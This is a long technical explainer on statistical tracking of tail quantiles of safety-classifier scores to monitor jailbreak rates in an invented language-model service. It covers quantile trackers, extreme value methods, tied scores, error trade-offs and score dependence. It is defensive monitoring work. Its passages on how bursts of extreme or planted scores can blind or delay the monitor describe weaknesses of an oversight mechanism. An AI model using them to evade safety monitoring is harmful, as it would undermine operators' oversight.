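The Frugal tracker of Ma and colleagues uses a random draw to decide whether to move, and each move is one unit. It works on whole numbers, but *Space-Efficient Private Estimation of Quantiles* (2025) explains how to use it on other data by multiplying each value by, say, 1,000 and dropping the remaining decimals, so that one unit is 0.001 on the original scale. The average move is the same as for a constant step of one unit, but the random draws double the variance of the moves. Since the constant-step tracker also stores just one number, an operator gains little from the Frugal version.

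A second version also stores the step size. The step grows while successive moves go in the same direction and shrinks when they alternate, and the estimate never jumps past the score that triggered the move. Ma and colleagues fed both versions 20,000 values from each of three distributions in turn, and the second version reached each new quantile much sooner. They decided against doubling the step each time because daily patterns in the data, which language model traffic also has, could then make the step huge and throw the estimate far off.

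DUMIQE (deterministic multiplicative incremental quantile estimator) adjusts its estimate in steps proportional to the estimate's current size. If all values become ten times larger, so do the steps, which suits quantities such as web traffic. DUMIQE fits log-odds poorly because they can be negative, and an estimate that starts above zero can never go below it under this rule. The zero point in the invented service is also arbitrary, since a constant was added to all scores, and a different constant would change the step size for no good reason.

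*Estimation of Multiple Quantiles in Dynamically Varying Data Streams* (Hammer, Yazidi and Rue, 2017) suggests tracking the exponential of the data instead, which is always positive. The exponential of log-odds is the odds, p/(1 − p). Multiplying the odds by 1 + λτ adds about λτ to the log-odds, so the result is nearly identical to the constant-step tracker.

The exponentially weighted tracker is a more substantial change, because its steps grow with the distance between the score and the estimate. If the estimate is far too low, the next exceedance pulls it up a long way. This alone would make it follow something closer to an average than a quantile, and the weight a corrects for that. If scores above the estimate are on average D₊ away from it and scores below are on average D₋ away, then

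a = (τ/D₊) / (τ/D₊ + (1 − τ)/D₋).

The distances cancel out in the average move, which is again proportional to τ − F(θ). Hammer and colleagues tested this tracker on simulated and real data, and it adapted to changes sooner than the older ones, including DUMIQE.

This method has two drawbacks for safety scores. First, the tracker has to estimate D₊ from exceedances alone, and it does so slowly by design. In one setup, the update rate for these averages was a hundredth of λ. With λ at 0.05, D₊ would reflect roughly the last 2,000 exceedances, or two days of the invented service's traffic at the 0.999 level. Second, a single extreme score now has more influence than a moderately high one, which matters if users plant scores.

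All of these rules need a step size that suits the speed of the drift. *Efficient Quantile Tracking Using an Oracle* (Hammer, Yazidi and colleagues, 2020) runs about a hundred trackers with different step sizes and uses whichever currently has the smallest estimated error. Its simulations and the tests by Ma and colleagues covered quantiles up to 0.9, and the 2017 experiments went up to about 0.99. Exceedances at 0.999 are at least ten times rarer than at any of these levels, so operators should test a tracker on their own past scores before relying on it.

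### Following several quantiles at once

An operator may want to follow the 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles together. If only the 0.999 quantile moves, the scores have changed far out in the tail, whereas a shift in all scores moves both.

When quantiles are tracked separately, their estimates can end up in the wrong order. Suppose one tracker estimates the 0.998 quantile at 7.00 and another estimates the 0.999 quantile at 7.02, with η = 0.05. A score of 7.01 raises the first estimate to about 7.05 and barely lowers the second, so the estimate for the 0.998 quantile is now higher than the one for the 0.999 quantile. Hammer and colleagues found in 2017 that nine closely spaced DUMIQE trackers got out of order at about one in three updates, and that three trackers spaced further apart did so at about one in eleven.

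To keep the estimates from crossing, they first reduced the step whenever two estimates came close, so that part of the gap always remained. They later acknowledged that the steps can become too small to keep up with the stream. *Joint Tracking of Multiple Quantiles Through Conditional Quantiles* (Hammer, Yazidi and Rue, 2019) instead tracks one quantile directly and the others by their distance from it. DUMIQE suits these distances because it never lets a positive estimate fall below zero, so the quantile estimates can't cross.

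A second algorithm in the same work uses the fact that a high quantile of all scores is also a less extreme quantile of the top scores. For example, the 0.999 quantile of all scores is the 0.9 quantile of the scores above the 0.99 quantile, because (0.999 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 0.9. An operator could therefore follow the 0.999 quantile by running a 0.9 quantile tracker on only the highest-scoring 1% of conversations.

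Linking the estimates complicates monitoring because a rise in the 0.99 estimate at first raises the 0.999 estimate too, even if the far tail has not changed. The 0.999 estimate returns to its earlier level only as the tracker corrects the distance between the two. In the invented service, the two quantiles are about 2.5 apart, far more than any sensible step, so separately tracked estimates would almost never cross. Joint tracking is worthwhile mainly for quantiles that lie close together.

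### Extrapolating from the tail

Windows and trackers both have few scores to use when the quantile is very high. The hypothetical service, for example, gets about four conversations an hour above the 0.9999 quantile. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, can be used to estimate such quantiles from the more plentiful scores just below them.

The method called peaks over threshold starts from a moderately high threshold t and looks at the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed t. For most common distributions, if t is high enough, the share of excesses larger than y is approximately

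(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

This curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and the shape γ sets how heavy the tail is. When γ is close to 0, the curve becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If N of n scores exceed t, the score that only a share q of conversations exceeds is about

t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1],

or t + σ · ln(N/(qn)) in the exponential case. With only harmless conversations in the invented service, 2% of scores exceed 3.91, and σ is 1. For q = 0.001 the formula gives 3.91 + ln 20, or 6.91, which is the correct 0.999 quantile.

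*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) adapted this to streams with an algorithm called SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold). SPOT starts with about 1,000 values, sets t at their 0.98 quantile and fits the curve to the 20 or so excesses. The formula then gives an alarm threshold for the chosen q. SPOT flags each later value above the alarm threshold as an anomaly and leaves it out of the fit. When a value falls between t and the alarm threshold, SPOT adds its excess over t to the others and fits the curve again. In a test on internet traffic, SPOT detected 86% of the network-attack traffic, with under 4% false positives.

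SPOT leaves anomalies out of its fit, which suits its purpose but makes it a poor quantile tracker. With q at 0.001, the alarm threshold in the invented service would start near 7, and the harmful conversations that score above 9 would never enter the fit. If the number of these conversations doubled, the threshold would not rise, so the operator would have to watch the count of anomalies instead.

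SPOT also assumes that the distribution stays the same. A variant called DSPOT first subtracts a moving average of recent normal values from each new value, then applies SPOT. This would cancel a harmless shift of 0.2 in all scores, but it doesn't help if only the shape of the tail changes. When Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper bound stayed too high after the peaks became smaller, because DSPOT keeps every past excess. They suggest keeping only the most recent ones. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes DSPOT as only slightly relaxing the assumption of an unchanging stream.

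Later work has modified the method. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses SPOT but multiplies its threshold by an additional factor, which must also be chosen. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a new curve to the top 2% of scores in each window, if there are at least 30 excesses, so old excesses drop out. It then sets each new threshold to 5% of the latest fit plus 95% of the previous threshold. After a lasting change, the threshold therefore needs about 14 windows to move halfway to its new level, or longer if a separate 5% limit on each change takes effect. With hourly windows, that would be at least half a day.

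A deeper problem is that the curve assumes a smooth tail, while harmful conversations may form a separate cluster at high scores, as they do in the invented service. If an operator there fits the exponential version to the top 2% of a day's scores, a doubling of the harmful share raises the fitted 0.999 quantile from 7.04 to 7.17, while the true one rises from 7.08 to 7.29. The fitted quantile rises less because much of the growing cluster is fitted as a slightly longer harmless tail. But it also varies less by chance, by about 0.02 a day compared with 0.04 for a quantile taken directly from the scores, so the doubling is about as easy to detect either way. Extrapolation therefore gains a service this large nothing at the 0.999 level. It is more useful for small services and more extreme levels, where there are too few exceedances for counting to be reliable.

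Researchers have also applied extreme value theory to language models, but with fixed sets of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased harmful queries to forecast how risky the worst query in an unseen set will be. Jones and colleagues, who fitted their line to only the ten highest scores, warn that their forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. Forecasts from a short window of live traffic would have the same weakness.

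### Saturated and tied scores

These methods work best when scores are spread out, but a classifier's probabilities often aren't. A rise from 7.00 to 7.21 in log-odds, about what doubling the harmful share causes in the invented service, moves the probability only from 0.99909 to 0.99926. A step size small enough to follow that change would be much too small near 0.5. A single step size works reasonably well across the log-odds scale.

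Converting scores to log-odds keeps them in the same order, so the same conversation is at the quantile. A sliding window therefore gives equivalent answers on both scales, and the conversion mainly helps with trackers and fitted curves.

The conversion also can't restore detail lost to rounding. If an operator stores probabilities to three decimals, log-odds of 9 and 10 both become 1.000. The number format can also cause rounding. In bfloat16, a compact format common in AI systems, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so probabilities computed in this format can't represent finite log-odds above about 5.5. Operators should therefore compute log-odds directly from the classifier's raw outputs and store them with enough precision.

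Guard models that write their verdict as text do not directly output a probability for each class, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out. An operator can use the probability of the model's first token as the score. If the operator instead asks the model to rate harm from 1 to 10, only ten scores are possible, and nearly every conversation is tied with many others.

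Tied scores can hide the change the operator is looking for. Suppose 0.4% of conversations have the maximum score of 1.000. The 0.999 quantile is then 1.000, and it stays there if the share doubles to 0.8%. A constant-step tracker hovers around 1.000 in both cases, because at least 0.4% of scores lie above any estimate just below 1.000 and none lie above 1.000 itself. Ma and colleagues warn of the same problem with their tracker, since even its smallest move can greatly change the share of scores above the estimate when many values equal the quantile. The guarantees of Han and colleagues do not cover tied scores because they assume a continuous distribution.

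Implementations also differ in how they treat a score equal to the estimate. Wei and colleagues count it as below, Hammer and colleagues (2020) count it as above, and the Frugal tracker ignores it. The choice hardly matters for finely graded scores, but with a ten-point rating and whole-number steps it can determine where the estimate ends up.

The operator can break ties by adding a little random noise to each score. Hammer and colleagues added a random fraction of a second to each time in a stream of tweets recorded only to the second. For scores with three decimals, the operator would add a random amount between 0 and 0.001. In the example above, the 0.999 quantile would then lie three quarters of the way through the top interval when 0.4% of conversations have the maximum score, and seven eighths of the way through when 0.8% do. The change becomes visible, but it is small and does not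 measure how harmful the tied conversations are. When this many scores are tied at the top, it is simpler to count them.

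## How large is the tracking error, and what is it made of?

A tracker's error has three parts: a starting error that fades, persistent random noise, and a lag behind a moving quantile. A larger step size shortens the lag but adds noise, so the best step size depends on how fast the quantile drifts. If the invented service's 0.999 quantile rises by 0.21 a day, even the best step size leaves a typical error of about 0.07.

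### Deriving the three parts

The derivation also uses the score density f at the quantile, which is the share of conversations in a narrow band of scores around the quantile, divided by the width of the band. In the invented service, f at the 0.999 quantile is 0.00084, so a band 0.01 wide contains about eight of the day's million conversations.

Let q be the true quantile and e = θ − q the error of a constant-step tracker. The tracker's average move is η(τ − F(θ)). Close to the quantile, F(θ) is about τ + fe, so the average move is −ηfe, and each new conversation removes a share ηf of the error on average. If the quantile itself rises by v per conversation, then

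new e = (1 − ηf)e − v + ηξ,

where ξ is the random part of the move. It averages zero and has variance τ(1 − τ), like a coin that lands heads with probability τ.

Without noise or movement, a starting error e₀ shrinks to e₀(1 − ηf)ⁿ, or about e₀ · exp(−ηfn), after n conversations. The tracker's response time is 1/(ηf) conversations, after which 37% of the starting error remains. After three response times, 5% remains.

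If the quantile stays put, the variance V of the error settles at the level where each conversation adds as much variance as it removes:

V = (1 − ηf)²V + η²τ(1 − τ).

Since ηf is tiny, the solution is V ≈ ητ(1 − τ)/(2f).

The lag comes only from the quantile's movement. Without noise, the error stops changing when e = (1 − ηf)e − v, which gives e = −v/(ηf). The tracker then trails the quantile by the distance the quantile moves in one response time.

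After the starting error has faded, the mean squared error is therefore

ητ(1 − τ)/(2f) + v²/(η²f²).

Setting its derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best step size:

η = (4v²/(fτ(1 − τ)))^(1/3).

At this step size, noise makes up two thirds of the mean squared error and lag one third.

These formulas assume that scores are independent, that the quantile moves steadily in one direction, and that the density is constant over the range of the error. The last assumption fails slightly in any tail, where the density falls as scores rise. In the long run the tracker's average move must be zero, so F(θ) averages exactly τ. Because F flattens as scores rise, θ then averages slightly too high. In the invented service the excess is about half the noise variance, a negligible 0.006 at η = 0.02.

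### The trade-off in the invented service

For a quantile that rises by 0.21 over a day, v is 0.00000021 per conversation. The formulas then give the following errors.

| Step size η | Noise (standard deviation) | Response time | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 60,000 conversations (1.4 hours) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0.06 | 200,000 conversations (4.8 hours) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
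| 0.002 | 0.034 | 600,000 conversations (14 hours) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The best step size is just under 0.006. Doubling it raises the typical error by only 19% and halving it raises the error by 29%, so the operator doesn't need to set it exactly. If the quantile takes a week to rise by 0.21, the best step size falls to 0.0016 and the typical error to 0.04.

If drift becomes eight times slower, the best step size is a quarter as large and the typical error halves. Han and colleagues' formula for sliding windows has the same exponents. A window of 2/(ηf) conversations has the same noise variance as the tracker. Under steady drift it also has the same lag, because its scores are on average 1/(ηf) conversations old. At η = 0.02, the matching window holds about 120,000 conversations. The tracker uses less memory than a window of the right length but is no more accurate.

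A sudden change has the same effect as a new starting error. Suppose the harmful share suddenly doubles, raising the 0.999 quantile from 7.08 to 7.29. With η = 0.02, the tracker covers half the distance in a little over an hour, but the rise is only about twice the noise. With η = 0.002, the rise is six times the noise, but the tracker takes about 11 hours to get halfway. Both times are slightly longer than the original density implies, because the additional harmful conversations push the quantile up to where harmless scores are rarer, which lowers the density f from 0.00084 to 0.00068.

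Traffic also has daily cycles, for instance because users in different time zones use the model differently. If the quantile swings up and down by 0.1 over the day, the tracker with η = 0.02 shows a swing of 0.094, about 1.4 hours late, while the tracker with η = 0.002 shows a swing of only 0.026, five hours late. An operator who wants to ignore the daily cycle may therefore prefer the small step even when the large one has a smaller total error.

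If the quantile wanders at random instead of drifting steadily, with independent movements of standard deviation s per conversation, movements in opposite directions partly cancel. The lag term becomes s²/(2ηf), and the best step size is η = s/√(τ(1 − τ)). For a quantile that typically wanders by 0.05 in a day, the best step size is 0.0016 and the typical error is 0.04.

### Support from proofs and experiments

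The noise formula has the firmest support, because Wei and colleagues proved it. They treated the tracker as a Markov chain, a process whose next position depends only on its current position and on chance. At τ = 0.999 every move is a whole multiple of η/1000, so the estimate moves along a grid. They showed that the estimate keeps returning to the region around the quantile and visits each grid point with a fixed long-run frequency. As η shrinks, the variance of these positions approaches ητ(1 − τ)/(2f).

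Their tests used only the 0.75 quantile. They estimated f from the stream and computed intervals meant to contain the true quantile 95% of the time. In 31 of 32 settings, the intervals contained it in 92% to 96% of 500 runs. In the other setting, which combined the smallest step, the shortest run and a heavy-tailed distribution, they contained it in 86%. Those runs lasted only about four response times, so error left over from the starting estimate is the likely cause. At the 0.999 quantile, four response times would take hundreds of thousands of conversations. The bell curve is also a rougher approximation at that quantile, because at η = 0.02 a single exceedance raises the estimate by about a fifth of its standard deviation.

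All three parts appear together in a bound that Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved for trackers whose average move is proportional to their error. With f as the constant of proportionality, the squared errors over T updates add up to at most

e₀²/(ηf) + ητ(1 − τ)T/(f(2 − ηf)) + W/(η²f²),

where W is the sum of the squared movements of the target. Under steady drift W is about Tv², so dividing by T gives the noise and lag terms derived above. A quantile tracker satisfies the assumption only near the quantile, since farther away its average move no longer grows in proportion to the error.

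Khodadadian's recommended step size has a 2 where the formula above has a 4, because he simplifies the noise term by replacing 2 − ηf with 1. His step is about a fifth smaller, which hardly changes the error.

He also proved that no method can improve on the tracker's guaranteed error by more than a constant factor in a simple model, where the target is one number and the noise follows a bell curve. Within a certain range of drift speeds, this holds even for methods that wait for all the data before estimating. The tracker's guaranteed error is 8,192 times the proven minimum, so the result confirms how the error grows with noise and drift, but a practical method could still beat the tracker by a useful margin.

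The lag term in the bound is far too loose for sudden changes. After a single jump of 0.21, the squared errors add up to about 0.21²/(2ηf). The bound gives 0.21²/(η²f²), which is about 120,000 times as large at η = 0.02. For jumps, an operator should use the starting-error formula instead.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, derived the same three parts for a broader class of problems, though that class still excludes the pinball loss far from the quantile. In one of their simulations, the tracker followed a 100-dimensional target that moved by 0.01 at each step. If the curvature of the loss, which plays the role of f, is 1 and the target keeps moving in one direction, the noise and lag terms predict squared errors of 1.05, 0.30 and 0.54 for step sizes of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The measured errors at the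 lowest noise level were 1.04, 0.29 and 0.53.

This close match is a little puzzling because Sahu and colleagues describe the movement as a random walk, which would have produced an error of only about 0.06 at the smallest step. The simulated target probably moved more steadily than a random walk would.

### Slow response in the tail

The tracker responds more slowly in the tail because the density f is lower there. With η = 0.02, its response time on the invented service's scores is about 100 conversations at the median, 5,000 at the 0.99 quantile and 60,000 at the 0.999 quantile. The noise increases much less, with standard deviations of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.11 respectively.

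The three trackers respond after about the same number of exceedances. During one response time, (1 − τ)/(ηf) scores exceed the tracked quantile, which is 50 scores for the median, 51 for the 0.99 quantile and 60 for the 0.999 quantile. This number depends almost entirely on η in an exponential tail, where f is roughly proportional to 1 − τ. A service with 10,000 conversations a day gets only ten exceedances a day at the 0.999 quantile, so its tracker would take six days to respond, compared with 1.4 hours for the invented service. Such a service should track a lower quantile or accept more noise.

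The tracker corrects a large error faster when its estimate is too low than when it is too high, a difference the simple formula leaves out. In the invented service, exp(e) − 1 shrinks by a fraction ηf per conversation on average, at least while the estimate is below the cluster of harmful scores. If a new version of the classifier raises all scores by 1.9, the tracker with η = 0.02 covers half the distance in about 20,000 conversations. If the new version lowers them by 1.9, it needs about 76,000. Many scores exceed an estimate that is far too low, so it rises quickly, while one that is too high can fall by at most η(1 − τ), or 0.00002, per conversation.

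This makes recovery after a burst slow. Suppose a customer runs a safety benchmark through the service, and 50 of its conversations score 12 within a few minutes. Each raises the estimate by about 0.02, so the estimate rises from 7.08 to 8.08. It then needs about 166,000 conversations, or four hours, to return to within 0.1 of the quantile. Even if no other conversation scored above the estimate, recovery would take at least 45,000 conversations.

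The tracker is also poor at revealing new changes while its estimate is too high. If the harmful share doubled just after the burst, the estimate would keep falling, only about 30% more slowly, and an operator watching the chart would hardly notice.

A sliding window of 120,000 conversations handles the burst somewhat better. Its quantile rises by 0.69, stays there for just under three hours, and drops back when the burst leaves the window. Reducing the step size to η = 0.002 limits the rise to 0.1, but half of that rise remains ten hours later.

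Older trackers with shrinking steps can get stuck almost permanently. *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015) gives an example in which the target is the 0.999 quantile of a standard bell curve, about 3.09. The step size at the i-th observation is about 297/i, a seemingly sensible choice because 297 is 1/f at that quantile, where f is the density. One early exceedance can raise the estimate by hundreds, after which it can fall by at most 0.297/i per observation, or a total of about 4 over the first million observations. A constant step avoids this problem because its largest possible fall never shrinks.

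The starting point matters for the same reason. In the invented service, a tracker with η = 0.02 comes within 0.1 of the 0.999 quantile after about 140,000 conversations if it starts at 0, but needs at least 240,000 if it starts at 12. An operator who has to guess a starting point should therefore guess low.

*Efficient Construction of Test-Inversion Confidence Intervals Using Quantile Regression* (2016) describes a more refined version of this idea for extreme quantiles. The algorithm starts with a less extreme quantile, which has plenty of observations on both sides, and moves toward the intended one as data accumulate. The paper reports that this was more accurate than the standard algorithm for extreme quantiles and small samples. An operator with stored scores can more simply start from the quantile of a recent window. The 0.999 quantile has a standard deviation of about 0.38 when computed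 from the latest 10,000 scores, and about 0.12 when computed from the latest 100,000.

### Conversations that depend on each other

Real scores are not independent. A user who tries one jailbreak often tries several more, and a popular prompt can spread among users within hours. Exceedances therefore arrive in groups, which give the tracker less information than the same number of independent exceedances would.

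*Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence* (Li, Lei and Wu, 2026) proves that, for trackers with shrinking steps, the noise formula still holds if the long-run variance Ω replaces τ(1 − τ). Ω is τ(1 − τ) plus twice the sum of the covariances between exceedances at each distance in the stream. If all exceedances came in groups of four, Ω would be about four times τ(1 − τ), and the noise would have twice the standard deviation.

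Suppose that in the invented service the 160 harmful exceedances a day come in groups of four, while the 840 harmless ones are independent. Then Ω is about 1.5 times τ(1 − τ), and the standard deviation at η = 0.02 rises from 0.11 to 0.13. Grouping has this effect even when other conversations arrive between the members of a group. The service handles about 12 conversations a second, so two conversations that a user starts five minutes apart have about 3,500 others between them. That is much less than the response time of 60,000 conversations, so the tracker responds almost as if the two had arrived together.

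Exchange-rate data suggest that such grouping can make tail estimates much less certain. Li and colleagues computed intervals for the 5% quantile of 11,727 daily changes in the yen–dollar rate. Allowing for dependence made the intervals 31% to 72% wider, which corresponds to a variance 1.7 to 3 times as large. Safety scores may be more or less dependent than exchange rates, but an operator can estimate Ω from stored scores.

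A larger Ω also reduces the best step size. If noise variance quadruples, the best step is about 37% smaller and the mean squared error grows 2.5-fold. Khodadadian proved that, in the same simple model, no method can avoid this growth in error as dependence increases, again up to a large constant. The error stops growing once dependence lasts much longer than the tracker's response time. A burst that long no longer acts as noise, because the tracker has time to follow it. The quantile of recent traffic has then moved, and the operator can decide whether to call the movement noise or drift.

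Dependence between scores also causes a bias. The tracker compares each score with an estimate that recent scores have just moved, and if those scores also help predict the new one, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose each exceedance lifts the estimate by 0.02 and is followed by three more conversations from the same user, each with a 0.6% chance of scoring between the old and new estimates. A score in that range would have counted as an exceedance before the lift but now counts as below the estimate. The tracker therefore misses about 1.8% of exceedances and settles roughly 0.02 too low.

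This bias depends on the order of events. In one example, Li and colleagues reversed a stream, and the bias shrank to a third of its original size. Reversal leaves the stream's quantiles and all covariances between exceedances unchanged, so standard measures of dependence can't reveal the bias.

For a single service, the bias is usually small compared with the noise: in the same example, it was 4.5% of the standard deviation after 48,000 observations. It matters more for an operator who averages trackers over many customers, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Li and colleagues calculate that the two would be equally large at about 500 streams.

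The proposed remedy is to compare each new score with an older estimate, from before the related scores arrived. This removes the bias caused by dependence without increasing the noise. It does not always reduce the total bias, because the bias caused by the curvature of F remains and may have been partly canceling the bias from dependence. In one test distribution, the delay increased the total bias by 26% to 53%. The proofs cover only shrinking steps and dependence that ends after a fixed number of observations. The reasoning about missed exceedances also applies to constant steps, but the exact size of the bias is uncertain there.

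### Momentum and averaging

Momentum, a common way to smooth such algorithms, adds a fraction β of the previous move to the next one. Sahu and colleagues argue that it can make tracking much worse. In their bounds, momentum multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − β) and the effect of the starting error by 1/(1 − β)². It also limits the step size for which the proof holds, and after a sudden change it keeps the estimate moving in an outdated direction for a while.

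In their simulation with 100 numbers, with a step of 0.10, β = 0.9 and the highest noise, the squared error was 4.3 without momentum, 40.7 with standard "heavy-ball" momentum and 21.4 with Nesterov's variant. But with a step of 0.01, β = 0.5 and the lowest noise, heavy-ball momentum reduced the error from 1.04 to 0.34.

Momentum produces most of this pattern by increasing the effective step size. It repeats a shrinking fraction of each move, so each move eventually adds up to 1/(1 − β) times its original size, and the effective step is η/(1 − β). A step of 0.01 with β = 0.9 should therefore behave like a plain step of 0.10. In the simulation, the squared errors at the three noise levels were 0.50, 2.36 and 3.90 with momentum, close to the 0.53, 2.54 and 4.29 for the plain method at 0.10. Momentum reduced the error where the original step was too small and increased it where the step was already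 large enough.

Momentum adds almost no benefit to a quantile tracker. Adding β = 0.9 to a tracker with η = 0.002 gives roughly the same result as using η = 0.02 without momentum, including the larger noise. Changing η directly is simpler and avoids instability when β is close to 1.

*Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* shows that, with a constant step, averaging the tracker's estimates over the whole run can leave a bias that matters for confidence intervals, even in very long runs. The paper therefore averages only the later part of the run, such as the second half, and uses a smaller step for longer runs. This suits a fixed quantile, but when the quantile moves, averaging the last m estimates adds a delay of about m/2 conversations. It also reduces noise noticeably only if m is well above the tracker's response time, because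 successive estimates are nearly identical. A smaller step size is a more direct way to get a smoother line.

### Choosing the step size without knowing the quantile

The best step size depends on v, the speed of the drift, which an operator doesn't know in advance. Hammer and colleagues therefore estimate each tracker's error while the tracker runs, even though they can't observe the true quantile.

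They estimate the bias from the share of recent scores below the tracker's estimate. If a tracker is supposed to follow the 0.9 quantile but only 86% of recent scores were below its estimate, the estimate is too low. They convert the gap of 0.04 into score units by multiplying it by 1/f, the slope of the quantile function. To estimate this slope, they run another tracker at a nearby level, such as 0.8, and divide the difference between the two estimates by the difference between the levels.

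They measure the variance by how much the estimate fluctuates around its own recent average, then add the squared bias to get an estimated mean squared error. This error estimate depends on how many scores lie below the tracker's estimate, not on how extreme they are, so a few huge scores can't distort it unless the tracker itself is sensitive to them.

Their method runs about 100 trackers in parallel and uses this estimated error to pick the best one at each moment. A second method needs less computation because it runs only three trackers, with step sizes λ/a, λ and aλ, for example with a = 1.5. After every thousand or so observations, it makes the best tracker's step size the new middle value. If the middle value changes, it restarts all three trackers from the best tracker's estimate.

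The two test streams alternated between fast and slow drift. In one, the scores followed a bell curve whose mean swung between 6 and 10, completing a cycle every 500 observations during fast phases and every 10,000 during slow ones. In the other, the spread changed along with the mean. Over ten million observations, the method with 100 trackers had close to the theoretical minimum error for the 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 quantiles. The method with three trackers also did well, but not as well, because it has to wait after each restart before it can compare errors again.

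Hammer and colleagues also applied the three-tracker method to the rate of tweets by Norwegian users around the terrorist attack of July 22, 2011. The method used smaller steps at night, when the rate was low and steady, and increased the step quickly after the bomb exploded in Oslo. The step size adapted sensibly to real data, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because the true quantile at each moment was unknown.

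These settings would not work at the 0.999 level. In the tests, the share of scores below the estimate was calculated from roughly the last few hundred observations, which at this level usually contain no score above the estimate. In the invented service, the bias estimate would fluctuate by about 1.9, while the actual errors are around 0.1. To reduce these fluctuations to 0.05, the method would have to average over about 280,000 conversations. Under Hammer and colleagues' rule of thumb, it could then adjust the step size only about once every 1.3 million conversations, which is less often than once a day.

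The slope estimate can also be inaccurate in the tail. In the invented service, a second tracker at 0.998 would give a slope of 784, while the true value of 1/f is 1,190. The estimated squared bias would then be less than half its true size, so the method would tend to choose steps that are too small.

Khodadadian proposes a related method that runs trackers with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which makes 21 trackers for a million updates. It averages their estimates, giving more weight to trackers with a smaller total squared error since the start. In theory it does nearly as well as the best single tracker. However, it measures each tracker's error against an additional observation that equals the target on average. A single safety score does not equal the 0.999 quantile on average, so the operator would have to use something like the quantile of a separate batch of conversations, which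 is only approximately unbiased.

The average pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile, so it can be used to compare trackers without estimating f or observing the quantile. This comparison is also slow in the tail, because an estimate that is 0.1 too high has an average loss only 0.0000042 above the minimum. In the invented service, this difference becomes as large as its random variation only after about 570,000 conversations.

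An operator with stored scores can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the step size from past data. For each moment in the past month, the operator computes the quantile of the scores in a window centered on that moment. This approximates the true quantile reasonably well, because a window with both earlier and later scores has no lag under steady drift. The operator then runs trackers with several step sizes over the same month and keeps the step size with the smallest error. Spacing the step sizes a factor of four apart is enough, since one will be within a factor of two of the best. The choice will suit future drift only to the extent that that drift resembles the past month's, so the operator should also test the step size on artificial changes, such as a sudden doubling in the number of highest-scoring conversations.

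## What does a moving tail quantile say about the jailbreak rate?

A rising tail quantile means high scores have become more common, either because harmful conversations have increased or because harmless ones now score higher. An operator who knows roughly how each kind of conversation scores can calculate how far an increase in harmful conversations would move the quantile, and can rule out some kinds of drift in harmless scores by comparing two quantiles. Other kinds of drift move the quantiles exactly as an increase in harmful conversations would. To recognize those, the operator has to split the traffic, replay old conversations or read some of the exceedances.

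### How far the quantile moves

The scores are a mixture of two groups. Let S₁(x) be the chance that a harmful conversation scores above x, and S₀(x) the same chance for a harmless one. The quantile q at level τ is the score at which

πS₁(q) + (1 − π)S₀(q) = 1 − τ.

If the harmful share grows by a small amount dπ, the share of conversations above the old quantile grows by (S₁(q) − S₀(q)) · dπ. The quantile has to rise until the tail is back to its fixed size, and a rise of dq removes a share f(q) · dq from the tail, where f is the density of all scores. Setting the two equal gives

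dq/dπ = (S₁(q) − S₀(q)) / f(q).

*Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) gives this formula for the effect of union membership on wages, with union members in place of harmful conversations.

At the 0.999 quantile of the invented service, S₁ is 0.80, and S₀ and f are both about 0.00084, so the formula gives about 950. Doubling the harmful share from 0.02% to 0.04% should then raise the quantile by 0.19, but the exact rise is 0.21 because the density falls as the quantile rises. The next two increases of 0.02 percentage points raise the quantile by 0.27 and 0.37, so steady growth in the harmful share looks like accelerating growth on a chart of the quantile.

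The formula assumes that S₁ and S₀ stay fixed while π changes. Martinez-Iriarte and Sun (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment*, call this distributional invariance and show how it fails. If a higher tuition subsidy brings more people into college, the newcomers may differ from the students who would have enrolled anyway, so the wages of existing graduates don't reliably predict the subsidy's effect. The resulting error can differ in sign across quantiles.

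New attackers may differ from existing ones in the same way. If 40% rather than 80% of the additional harmful conversations in the invented service scored above 9, the quantile would rise by 0.10. An operator who relied on the old S₁ would conclude that harmful conversations had increased by about half, when they had actually doubled.

### Choosing the level

The best level depends on how many harmful conversations score high. The table shows what happens at five levels when the share of harmful conversations on the invented service doubles. For the last row, the density of the high harmful scores falls off above 9 like e^(−(x − 9)), which gives them their average of 10.

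| Level | Conversations above it per day | Rise after doubling | Daily chance movement | Rise divided by chance movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.9995 | 500 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 |

An additional 160 high scores barely move the 0.9 quantile, because 100,000 scores lie above it. The signal is clearest at the 0.9995 quantile, where the tail is only about three times as large as the group of high-scoring harmful conversations.

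The 0.9999 quantile already lies among the harmful scores, so its movement depends mostly on how spread out those scores are. If they were all within 0.1 of each other, doubling the jailbreak rate would move this quantile by less than 0.02, and if they all equaled the classifier's maximum, it would not move at all. The operator rarely has enough labeled harmful conversations to know the spread, so it can't convert a movement in this quantile into a number of conversations.

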